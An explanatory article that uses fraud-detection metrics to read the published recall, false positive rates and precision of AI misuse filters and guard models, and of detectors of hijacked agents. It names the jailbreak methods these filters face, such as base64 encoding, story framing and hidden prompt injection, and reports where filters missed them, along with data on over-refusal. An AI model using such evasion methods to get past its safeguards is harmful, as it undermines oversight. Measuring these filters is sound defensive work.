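The Fraud Detection Handbook shows the effect with an experiment on its simulated payments. It trained five models on one week of data, skipped the next week because banks learn of many frauds late, and tested the models on the week after that. The test week contained 385 frauds and 57,879 genuine payments, a fraud rate of 0.66%, which is almost four times the rate in the Brussels dataset.

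Two of the models were single decision trees. A decision tree sorts payments into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no questions, for example about the amount, and gives every payment in a leaf the same score. The first tree was limited to two questions in a row, so it had four leaves and four possible scores. The second had no such limit and was grown until each leaf contained only frauds or only genuine payments from the training week, so it gave every payment a score of either 1 or 0.

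The unlimited tree had the better AUROC, 0.788 compared with 0.763. On average precision it lost clearly, with 0.309 compared with 0.496.

The counts behind these areas explain the reversal. A detector with only two scores has one useful threshold, and both of its areas follow from the recall, false positive rate and precision at that threshold:

AUROC = ½ · (1 + TPR − FPR)

average precision = TPR · precision + (1 − TPR) · π

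The second term is there because the remaining frauds share the bottom score with nearly all the genuine payments, so the only way to catch them is to flag everything, at a precision of π. For the unlimited tree, the published areas fit about 223 frauds caught and 199 false alarms. The counts for the depth-two tree are less certain, because it has more than one useful threshold. Treating its higher-scoring leaves as a single group gives roughly the following:

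| | AUROC | Average precision | Frauds caught (of 385) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited tree | 0.788 | 0.309 | about 223 | about 199 | 53% |
| Depth-two tree | 0.763 | 0.496 | about 200 | about 15 | 93% |

The unlimited tree catches about 20 more frauds, which raises recall by five or six percentage points. It also produces about 185 more false alarms, but these add only 0.3 points to the false positive rate because there are 57,879 genuine payments. AUROC therefore rises, but average precision falls because nearly half of the tree's flags are wrong and, with only two scores, it can't rank the more likely frauds first.

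Which tree a bank should use also depends on how many payments its team can check, which neither average precision nor the area under the ROC curve takes into account. If the team can check 700 payments that week, it can check all 422 that the unlimited tree flags and find about 20 more frauds than with the depth-two tree. If it can check only 200, it will find about 185 frauds with the depth-two tree and about 105 with the unlimited tree.

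### Precision at k

Precision at k builds the size of the team into the measure. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* defines it for a single day. Sort the day's payments by score, take the k highest, where k is the number that investigators can check in a day, and calculate the share of these that are fraudulent:

precision at k = frauds among the k highest-scored payments / k

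For periods longer than a day, precision at k is the average of the daily values. With k set to 100, the depth-two tree caught 26 frauds on the first day, for a precision of 0.26. Its daily precision ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 over the week, with a mean of 0.291.

Even a perfect detector would have scored 0.55 on the first day, because there were only 55 frauds and at least 45 of the 100 alerts had to be false. The average maximum for the week was also 0.55, so the tree, with a score of 0.291, found a little over half of the fraud it could have found.

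The low figure can also be reconciled with the tree's estimated precision of 93% if the rough counts above are right. By those counts, the tree gave a high score to only about 30 payments a day. The calculation has to fill the other 70 places with payments that have the same low score as thousands of others, chosen in effect at random. Precision at k assumes that the team always makes all k checks, but a bank could skip those 70.

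The order of alerts within the top k makes no difference. If k is 100, a fraud ranked first counts the same as one ranked 100th, and a fraud ranked 101st isn't counted. This is reasonable if the team checks all 100 alerts by the end of the day.

Precision at k also changes with traffic. If a bank doubles its customers while its fraud rate and number of investigators stay the same, twice as many frauds could fill the top 100 places. Precision at 100 will usually rise, even though the detector is no better. Precision at k is therefore comparable between two banks only if they have similar traffic, fraud rates and numbers of investigators.

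### Counting cards instead of payments

A thief with a working card number will often use it several times. If a detector flags five payments from the same card, an investigator makes only one phone call and reviews all the card's recent payments together. Precision at k would still count five successes, and the five alerts would fill five of the 100 places.

Card precision at k counts cards instead. Each card takes the highest score among its payments that day, and it counts as compromised if at least one of those payments was fraudulent. The measure is the share of compromised cards among the k cards with the highest scores. The Fraud Detection Handbook then makes a further correction. Once investigators have found a compromised card, the bank blocks it, so its later payments should not count. Here are the results for the depth-two tree, with k = 100 throughout:

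| Day | Frauds | Frauds caught | Compromised cards | Cards caught | Cards caught if earlier finds are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 26 | 50 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 60 | 35 | 54 | 35 | 32 |
| 3 | 56 | 26 | 51 | 26 | 27 |
| 4 | 56 | 33 | 54 | 32 | 25 |
| 5 | 59 | 30 | 55 | 30 | 23 |
| 6 | 58 | 35 | 54 | 34 | 26 |
| 7 | 41 | 19 | 38 | 19 | 12 |
| Mean precision | | 0.291 | | 0.286 | 0.241 |

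Counting cards instead of payments makes little difference here, because few of the simulated cards had more than one fraud on the same day. Blocking has a larger effect, reducing the week's total from 200 cards to 169, because without it the same detected card is counted again on later days.

All these figures leave out the easiest cases. Before testing, the evaluators removed payments from cards that the bank would have known were compromised, based on the training week. This reduced the number of frauds per day from 74–91 to 41–60. Leaving those payments in would have credited the detector with catching fraud on cards that the bank should already have blocked.

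Even card precision does not measure how quickly a detector catches fraud within a day. A detector that flags a stolen card at the first fraudulent payment that day scores the same as one that flags it at the fifth, when the thief may have spent most of the money.

The Fraud Detection Handbook recommends reporting AUROC, average precision and card precision at k. For a bank with a fixed team of investigators, card precision at k is the closest of the three to the team's work.

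### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Some banks limit the share of genuine customers they will refuse, then measure how much fraud a detector catches within that limit. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues used this measure for their Bank Account Fraud datasets in *Turning the Tables* (2022). Most of them work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. Each dataset contains a million artificial applications that imitate a real bank's online applications for new accounts. In the original data, 0.85% to 1.5% of applications were fraudulent, depending on the month.

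For fraud in bank applications, the measure is recall at the threshold where the false positive rate is 5%. According to Jesus and colleagues, this metric is "typically imposed by clients", because a customer whom the bank wrongly refuses may go to a competitor. A 5% limit would be unworkable for card payments, where fraud is much rarer. Even at perfect recall, it would produce more than 300 false alarms for each fraud when 0.015% of payments are fraudulent, compared with about five when 1% of applications are.

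A single limit for all customers can also hide large differences between them. With the best models that Jesus and colleagues trained on their main dataset, genuine applicants over 50 were more than three times as likely as younger ones to be wrongly flagged. About 23% of applicants were over 50, so an overall rate of 5% would mean wrongly flagging roughly 3% of genuine younger applicants and 11% of genuine older ones.

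### False alarms for each true alert

Fraud departments also track how many of their suspicions turn out to be wrong. A convenient form is the number of false alerts for each true one:

false alerts per true alert = FP / TP = (1 − precision) / precision

The depth-two tree's precision at 100 of 0.291 means about 2.4 false alerts for each true one. This ratio contains the same information as precision, but a manager can convert it into staff time more easily. If each call takes ten minutes, for example, 2.4 false alerts add 24 minutes to the time needed to find each fraud.

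*Does Your Fraud Department Have the Right KPIs?*, a guide from the fraud-software seller FICO, defines false positives as suspected cases that investigation shows are not fraud. A rate calculated among suspected cases is the share of flags that are false, not the false positive rate of a ROC curve.

### The share of fraud value stopped

Counting frauds treats a stolen €5 and a stolen €5,000 alike. Banks care about the difference, so they also calculate recall by value:

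share of value stopped = value of fraud stopped / (value of fraud stopped + value of fraud lost)

If a detector stops one fraud of €970 and misses two, worth €10 and €20, its recall is 33% by number and 97% by value. Researchers can calculate recall by value on the Brussels dataset because it includes the amount of each payment.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body of British banks, uses this measure for the whole industry. In 2025, banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. For cards alone, they stopped £1,333.3 million and lost £594.9 million, so they stopped 69%. The same calculation gives 61% for 2016 and 65% for 2021.

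The number of frauds and their total value can move in opposite directions. British card losses were 11% lower in 2025 than in 2018, but the number of cases was 44% higher. UK Finance counts cases by defrauded card, not by customer. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. In the European Economic Area, the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, about twice the average card payment of €36. The fraud rate was therefore higher by value (0.033%) than by number (0.015%).

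Value stopped measures all of a bank's defences together, including PIN checks and blocking rules, so a bank can't use it to tell whether its scoring model has improved. It also ignores false alarms, so a bank that declined every payment would score 100%.

Decline rates cover false alarms, and they too can be measured by number or by value. FICO reports that one client reduced the number of payments it declined on suspicion of fraud by 58% and their value by 25%, which implies that most of the payments it stopped declining were small. According to FICO, the client kept $74 million in sales it would otherwise have lost and avoided an additional $13.2 million in fraud. FICO is reporting on its own product, but if the figures are right, false alarms had been costing this client far more than the fraud it was missing.

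## What do AI companies and researchers report about misuse filters?

Companies that run misuse filters usually publish either the share of attacks a filter stopped in a test or the share of ordinary traffic it refused. They seldom publish both for the same data, so outsiders can rarely work out a filter's operating point. Independent researchers measure recall and the false positive rate together, but most cases in their test sets are harmful, and they can't test the filters that the largest companies put around their own models.

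### Attacks stopped

In February 2025, Anthropic presented its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial requests and replies. A model wrote these from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic tested the filters on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. The filters reduced the share of jailbreaks that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

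Claude and the filters together refused 95.6% of the 10,000 attack prompts, but Claude would have refused 14% without the filters. Of the 8,600 attacks that worked on Claude alone, about 440 still worked with the filters, so the filters stopped about 94.9% of them. This figure is closer to the filters' recall than 95.6% is. The test included no harmless requests, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, precision or an ROC curve.

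A filter's recall also depends on the model it is used with, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) illustrates. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and turned off blocking to count what each layer would have caught. One filter checks the prompt and another checks the images. The reference label was the consensus of ten judgements by a third model.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
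|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The filters missed violating images three times as often in thinking mode, but the violating images that would have reached the user made up about the same share of all images in both modes. OpenAI explains that the thinking model turns many bad requests into acceptable images, which leaves fewer violations to catch. Recall may be lower because the remaining violations are harder to recognise, though OpenAI doesn't claim this. If a company improves its model's own refusals, its filter's recall could therefore fall even if the filter stays the same.

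The table has no false positive rate because OpenAI counted the filters' catches only among images that broke the rules. OpenAI also tested its image filter for biological risks on 772 images. It says the filter's recall and precision are comparable to those of its text filters but gives neither number.

### Refusals in real traffic

Anthropic tested how the first Constitutional Classifiers affected ordinary users on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from its free and paid chat service. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters than without them. This difference, about 19 conversations, was too small to be statistically significant.

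The 0.38% is therefore an increase in the refusal rate, though Cunningham and colleagues later described it as the rate itself, "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic". The full rate would also include the conversations that Claude refused on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.38% with a 0.05% flag rate for their newer system, which they measured in a shadow deployment, where the filter scores real traffic without acting on it. The flag rate includes exchanges that Claude would have refused anyway, while the older figure counts only added refusals, so the comparison, if anything, understates the improvement. Chance is a bigger problem, because the older figure is based on so few conversations.

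Anthropic describes the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The false positive rate is about the same under either description, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Even if every flag was wrong, the rate was only about 0.05%. Calculating precision would require knowing how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. A low flag rate is also no evidence of high recall, since a filter that flags nothing has zero recall. Anthropic also reports that people paid to break the newer system found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That is a count of successful methods per attempt, which can't be converted into recall.

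Companies rarely publish the results of reviewing what their filters flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an exception. After discovering that the filters had been off, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the affected period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or nine in a million if each chat is one transcript. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, meaning commissioned attempts to defeat a safeguard. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both peaceful and harmful uses.

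Whether those flags were mistakes depends on whether the reference label marks content or misuse. A red-teamer's request for help with a pathogen is a true positive if the label marks content, because the model had instructions to look for such requests, but a false positive if it marks misuse. When judged by misuse, none of the 62 flags that staff checked in full was clearly right. Card issuers have less trouble with this distinction because a cardholder can usually tell them whether a payment was genuine.

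### A nuclear filter tested on artificial prompts

In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, developed a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency couldn't share classified information and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on hundreds of artificial prompts. The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

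Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmful prompts, but we can calculate it from these figures. All the errors were misses, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 400 prompts, about 108 were harmless, far too few to tell whether the false positive rate is nearer 1% or 0.01%.

The developers also refined the filter over several rounds, using the agency's comments on its results. If the final test reused prompts from earlier rounds, the published figures probably overstate the filter's performance somewhat.

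Anthropic runs the filter on a percentage of Claude's conversations, where it has produced false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the filter performs well in practice, but it doesn't report recall, flag rate or precision for real traffic.

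### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is unusual in giving both recall and precision. OpenAI guards GPT-5's reasoning models with two filters in a row. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether a message or reply contains dangerous help. OpenAI had tested both filters for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and reused the results:

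| Filter | What it looks for | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology of any kind | 96.0% | 73.7% | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology among other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | 0.730 |

A false positive means something different in each row. For the topical classifier, it is a conversation about something other than biology. Sending that conversation to the monitor takes some computing time but doesn't bother the user. A false positive of the monitor can block a legitimate biologist. OpenAI says that it favored high recall over precision and that the filters will sometimes prevent safe uses.

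The card doesn't give the share of positive cases in either test, and without it the false positive rate remains unknown. Solving the precision formula for it gives:

FPR = TPR · π / (1 − π) · (1 − precision) / precision

The reasoning monitor's published recall and precision are consistent with a false positive rate of 46% if half the test cases were dangerous, 5% if a tenth were, and 0.5% if one in a hundred was. At 46%, the monitor would be unusable on ordinary biology questions, while 0.5% might be acceptable.

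The test was also deliberately hard. It included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, as well as borderline cases between high and low risk. The security company Gray Swan separately had people attack GPT-5 with requests related to biological weapons, and OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successful jailbreaks. The same monitor would have blocked 58 of them. OpenAI attributes the other two to grading errors, which would make recall 100% on this set, compared with 84% on the harder test. Neither set is a random sample of what dangerous users ask.

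OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, describes the safeguards as largely unchanged. By OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company was measuring the model's own refusals and its misuse monitor separately. The figures for the model are easy to mistake for a filter's recall and false positive rate:

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
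| Safe replies to requests with peaceful and harmful uses | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

OpenAI calls the change in the last row a slight regression. As an error rate, wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. The 2.2% rate is more than 40 times the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's filter, but the comparison is unfair to OpenAI because its test consisted of biology prompts, while Anthropic's figure covers all traffic.

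### From AUPRC to F1

Researchers have also released many guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request or reply is harmful. Early work relied on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which OpenAI used in its 2022 paper on content moderation and Meta used for the first Llama Guard in 2023.

OpenAI still reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for the moderation model it offers to developers. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each of 13 categories, from tests in September 2024. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC falls as positives become rarer, and the document doesn't give the share of positives in each category, so the low score for threatening harassment may not mean that the model is poor at recognising threats.

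The pattern of the scores suggests that rarity explains part of the range. Seven of the 13 categories are narrower versions of another, such as threatening harassment within harassment, or sexual content involving minors within sexual content. All seven have a lower AUPRC than the broader category:

| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower category | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
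| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent | 0.826 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |

This would be expected if the model ranked cases equally well in both categories but the narrower one had fewer positives. The narrower categories could also be harder to classify. A reader could tell these explanations apart if given the share of positives, or AUROC alongside AUPRC.

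More recent guard models usually come with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

One likely reason for the change is that some filters are language models that reason about a policy and then answer "harmful" or "harmless" without giving a graded score. Researchers therefore have no threshold to vary and can't plot a precision-recall or ROC curve.

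OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores for six models on two public test sets. One is the set OpenAI released with its 2022 paper, and the other is ToxicChat, which contains messages real users sent to a chatbot. Scores range from 78.7% to 82.9% on the OpenAI set and from 75.9% to 81.3% on ToxicChat. The larger of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on the OpenAI set and 79.3% on ToxicChat. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat it.

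These similar scores come from test sets with different shares of harmful cases, about 31% in OpenAI's set and 7% in ToxicChat. A filter that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 47% on the first and 13% on the second. The F1 score alone doesn't determine the false positive rate, but if we assume that precision and recall are equal, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has a rate of about 8% on OpenAI's set and 1.6% on ToxicChat. The rate on ToxicChat is one-fifth as high even though the model's F1 score there is slightly lower. Both rates are well above the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allow on ordinary chats.

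Very different filters can also have the same F1 score. A filter can score 82.9% with precision and recall both at 82.9%, with perfect recall and 71% precision, or with perfect precision and 71% recall. In fraud detection, a bank that misses nearly a third of all fraud could likewise score the same as one that misses none but raises many more false alarms.

### BELLS

Most published figures come from the companies that make the filters. The French AI safety centre CeSIA tested filters independently with BELLS, a benchmark for systems that supervise language models. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia et al., 2025) reports the results. The tests, run in January and February 2025, used 990 direct prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Some jailbreaks encoded the text, for example in base64, some wrapped it in a story,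 and some came from a program that keeps rewriting a prompt until a model complies.

Researchers compared specialised products, including Lakera Guard, LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, with general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The general models, instructed only to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, did better than all the specialised products. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as weapons of mass destruction and hacking. LLM Guard detected elaborate jailbreaks well, but its recall was zero when the same kind of request was encoded in base64.

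Some products seemed to react to the jailbreak rather than the request. According to Mariaccia and colleagues, they flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a question about how to make hot chocolate, but often missed a plain question about building a bomb. The comparison was harsh on some products, such as Prompt Guard, which is built to detect jailbreaks and not harmful subjects. The team replied that a filter in real use has to detect both.

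The team ranked systems by a "BELLS score". Half the weight goes to the false positive rate on direct harmless prompts, a quarter to recall on direct harmful prompts and a quarter to recall on jailbreaks. If the false positive rate enters as one minus the rate, and TPR is the average of the two recalls, then:

BELLS score = ½ · (1 + TPR − FPR)

This is the formula for the AUROC of a detector with only two scores, which we used for the unlimited decision tree in the fraud experiment. It has the same weakness. A filter that flags nothing gets 50%, and cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the score by less than half a point, even though it would remove nine-tenths of the false alarms on a real platform. The score also leaves out harmless prompts in jailbreak form because the team considered them ambiguous, so the products that flagged the hot chocolate question came last even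 without losing points for it.

Mariaccia and colleagues found that, on about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a request it had classified as harmful or refused one it had classified as harmless. For Mistral Large and Grok-2, the figure was above 50%. This is a further reason to put a filter around a model, because having the model classify each request first and acting on the result would catch some requests that it would otherwise fulfil.

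### BELLS-O and what it changed

A year later, the general models' lead was mostly gone. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, this time running nearly every specialised product only on the task it was made for. They also recorded how long each system took and what it cost.

The request test has 1,400 prompts, of which 1,100 (79%) are harmful. The best system, Alibaba's specialised model Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 0.0% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. The difference in recall was not statistically significant. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per prompt and gpt-oss-120b took 0.72 seconds. On 1,300 pairs of requests and replies, 77% of them harmful, general and specialised systems again tied for the best recall,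 at 94% to 96%.

The very low false positive rates come from an easy test. Waibl and colleagues included only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts. Only 300 prompts were harmless, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 0.33%, more than six times the rate at which Anthropic's filter flags real traffic.

Jailbreaks gave very different results. Here the test includes harmless requests in jailbreak form, which are hard negatives, and the researchers count a flag on them as a mistake:

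| System | Type | Recall on jailbreaks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 3B | General | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Ministral 14B | General | 68.3% | 9.7% |

GPT-5.2's false positive rate was 0.0% on ordinary replies and 15.9% here, and Ministral 3B's was 1.7% on ordinary requests and 29.3% here. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which harmless cases were tested.

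Newer and larger models mostly had fewer false alarms, but they rarely caught more attacks. GPT-5.4 caught fewer than GPT-5.2, and Ministral 14B caught fewer than Ministral 3B. Developers could have produced the same pattern by moving the threshold, so single operating points don't make clear how much the newer models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved more clearly on Sonnet 4.5, with slightly higher recall and a false positive rate of 14.4% instead of 25.6%.

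The labels are disputable, because someone who encodes a harmless question in base64 may be testing the filter before sending a harmful one, and an operator might want to know about it. If the label were "jailbreak attempt" instead of "harmful request", many of Lakera Guard's false alarms would count as correct detections. One of the four jailbreak datasets also builds all its harmless prompts from a single sentence, wrapped in hundreds of ways, so a system that misjudges that sentence will do badly on the whole set.

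Specialised detectors still outperformed general models at catching prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models were probably at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked them about harm, not about injected instructions.

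Waibl and colleagues also found that artificial test data can inflate a filter's score. In their first run, a small model from the company Mistral caught about 97% of the 1,100 harmful requests and won easily, but an uncensored version of another Mistral model had written 380 of those requests. After a different model paraphrased those 380, the winner's recall fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A drop of three points overall means a drop of roughly nine points on the paraphrased prompts. Anthropic also tested its first Constitutional Classifiers and its nuclear filter on artificial prompts, and it had trained the Constitutional Classifiers on text written with Claude's help. Outsiders can't run these filters, so it is unknown whether this raised their scores.

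### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to making companies publish error rates. Article 15 requires online intermediaries, except small firms, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, they must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report twice a year and break these indicators down by language. The Act doesn't prescribe a metric, so a platform could satisfy the wording by reporting plain accuracy, which is nearly useless when harm is rare.

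It is less clear that the reporting duty covers AI chat services. The Act applies to services that transmit or store information for their users, and to search engines. It defines content moderation as action against material that users provide. Uploaded files and publicly shared chats fit that definition fairly well, but a chatbot's reply doesn't, because the company's own model wrote it. A chat service that searches the web may count as a search engine for that function. Even then, a filter that stops the model from explaining how to make a nerve agent might fall outside the duty.

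The EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI models names risks that developers should guard against, including chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Waibl and colleagues matched their categories of harm to the code. It sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate for a filter.

Disclosure is therefore largely voluntary, and some buyers get very little information. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that people choosing a detector for child-abuse images typically can't find out how it performs or even what kind of images its makers trained it on. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for the company's own detector of such images.

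### The published figures side by side

The table leaves out results that consist only of an AUPRC or F1 score.

| System | Test data | Share of harmful cases | Recall | False positive or flag rate | Precision given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks | 100% | about 95% of attacks that beat Claude alone | – | No |
| Same | 5,000 real conversations | Not given | – | Refusals up 0.38 points | No |
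| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Real traffic | Not given | – | 0.05% flagged | No |
| Anthropic's nuclear filter | Hundreds of synthetic prompts | about 73% (calculated) | 94.8% | 0% | No, but 100% follows |
| OpenAI's topical classifier | Biology and other conversations | Not given | 96.0% (of biology) | Not given | 73.7% |
| OpenAI's reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard biology cases | Not given | 83.8% | Not given | 64.7% |
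| ChatGPT Images 2.0, standard | Images from adversarial prompts | 22.0% | 96.1% | Not given | No |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking | Images from adversarial prompts | 6.7% | 87.5% | Not given | No |
| Qwen3Guard | BELLS-O requests | 79% | 94.9% | 0.0% | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | BELLS-O requests | 79% | 93.5% | 0.3% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | BELLS-O jailbreaks, four datasets | about 86% in one dataset, about 91% in another | 86.4% | 12.5% | No |
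| Lakera Guard | Same | Same | 95.3% | 81.9% | No |

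## What share of a misuse filter's flags is right?

Outsiders can estimate a misuse filter's precision from its flag rate, but they have to assume what share of harm it catches and how common harm is.

### Precision from the flag rate

Among N cases, a filter raises πN · recall correct flags and N · flag rate flags in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

precision = π · recall / flag rate

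This gives the same result as the formula with the false positive rate, because that formula's denominator is the flag rate. It is easier to use, since an operator can count flags without checking whether they are right.

The table applies it to two rates for Anthropic's filters, 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers and 0.05% for the newer system, with an assumed recall of 90%.

| Base rate | Harmful cases per million | Caught | Precision at a 0.38% flag rate | Precision at a 0.05% flag rate |
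|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 24% | impossible |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 2.4% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 0.24% | 1.8% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02% | 0.18% |

Only the 0.05% is a measured flag rate. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals with the first filters, so using it as a flag rate assumes they flagged nothing Claude would have refused anyway. The 90% recall is also an assumption. The first filters stopped about 95% of the synthetic attacks that worked on Claude alone, but real misuse may be easier or harder to catch. The base rates are the least certain input and matter most. Precision that is 18% in the table would be 10% with 50% recall and 20% with 100% recall, while a tenfold change in the base rate changes precision tenfold.

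One cell is impossible because the filter would have to catch 900 harmful cases per million with only 500 flags. A flag rate therefore limits how common harm can be:

π ≤ flag rate / recall

If a filter has 90% recall and flags 0.05% of cases, at most one case in 1,800 is harmful. If it catches only 10% of harmful cases at the same flag rate, the limit rises to one in 200. The filter must therefore be known to catch most harm before a low flag rate is good evidence that harm is rare.

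The ratio of two filters' precision on the same traffic can be calculated without the base rate, because it cancels. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, a filter passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut these handovers by about 85% in testing. If recall stayed the same, precision rose by a factor of 1 / 0.15, or almost seven. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't give either filter's recall.

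### The effect of a realistic base rate

Precision in published tests falls sharply when the base rate is realistic. In the BELLS-O test of requests, where 79% of prompts were harmful, gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged one of 300 harmless ones, so its precision was 99.9%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 3%.

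The reasoning monitor that OpenAI used with GPT-5 has a published precision of 64.7%, but the share of dangerous cases in the test is unknown. At a rate of one dangerous case in 10,000, precision would fall to about 0.02% if half the test cases were dangerous, and to 1.8% if one in a hundred were. OpenAI's topical classifier screens conversations first, so dangerous cases are more common among those the monitor checks than on the platform as a whole.

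### Detectors for hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a tool's output. The detectors score the record of each finished session, and an alert sends the session to an analyst.

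The researchers first audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed normal sessions with attacks or other anomalies, the latter made up 16% to 86% of cases. No evaluation varied that share to see how precision would change. Only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, and six included no test on data from a second source. The eleven came from targeted searches, so the audit may have missed others.

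Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. One detector, a simple statistical model called a logistic regression, used the names of the tools called and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls. Its AUROC was 0.879. They set its threshold to catch 80% of attacks in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the other sessions.

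The detector's precision is about 80% on the test set, where half of the sessions are attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, precision falls to 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At that rate, an analyst responsible for 1,000 sessions would receive 203 alerts, about 15 of them real, and the detector would miss about five attacks. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision is 0.4%.

The table compares this detector with five others. AlignmentCheck, released by Meta, is a set of instructions for a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request.

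| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Logistic regression, tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
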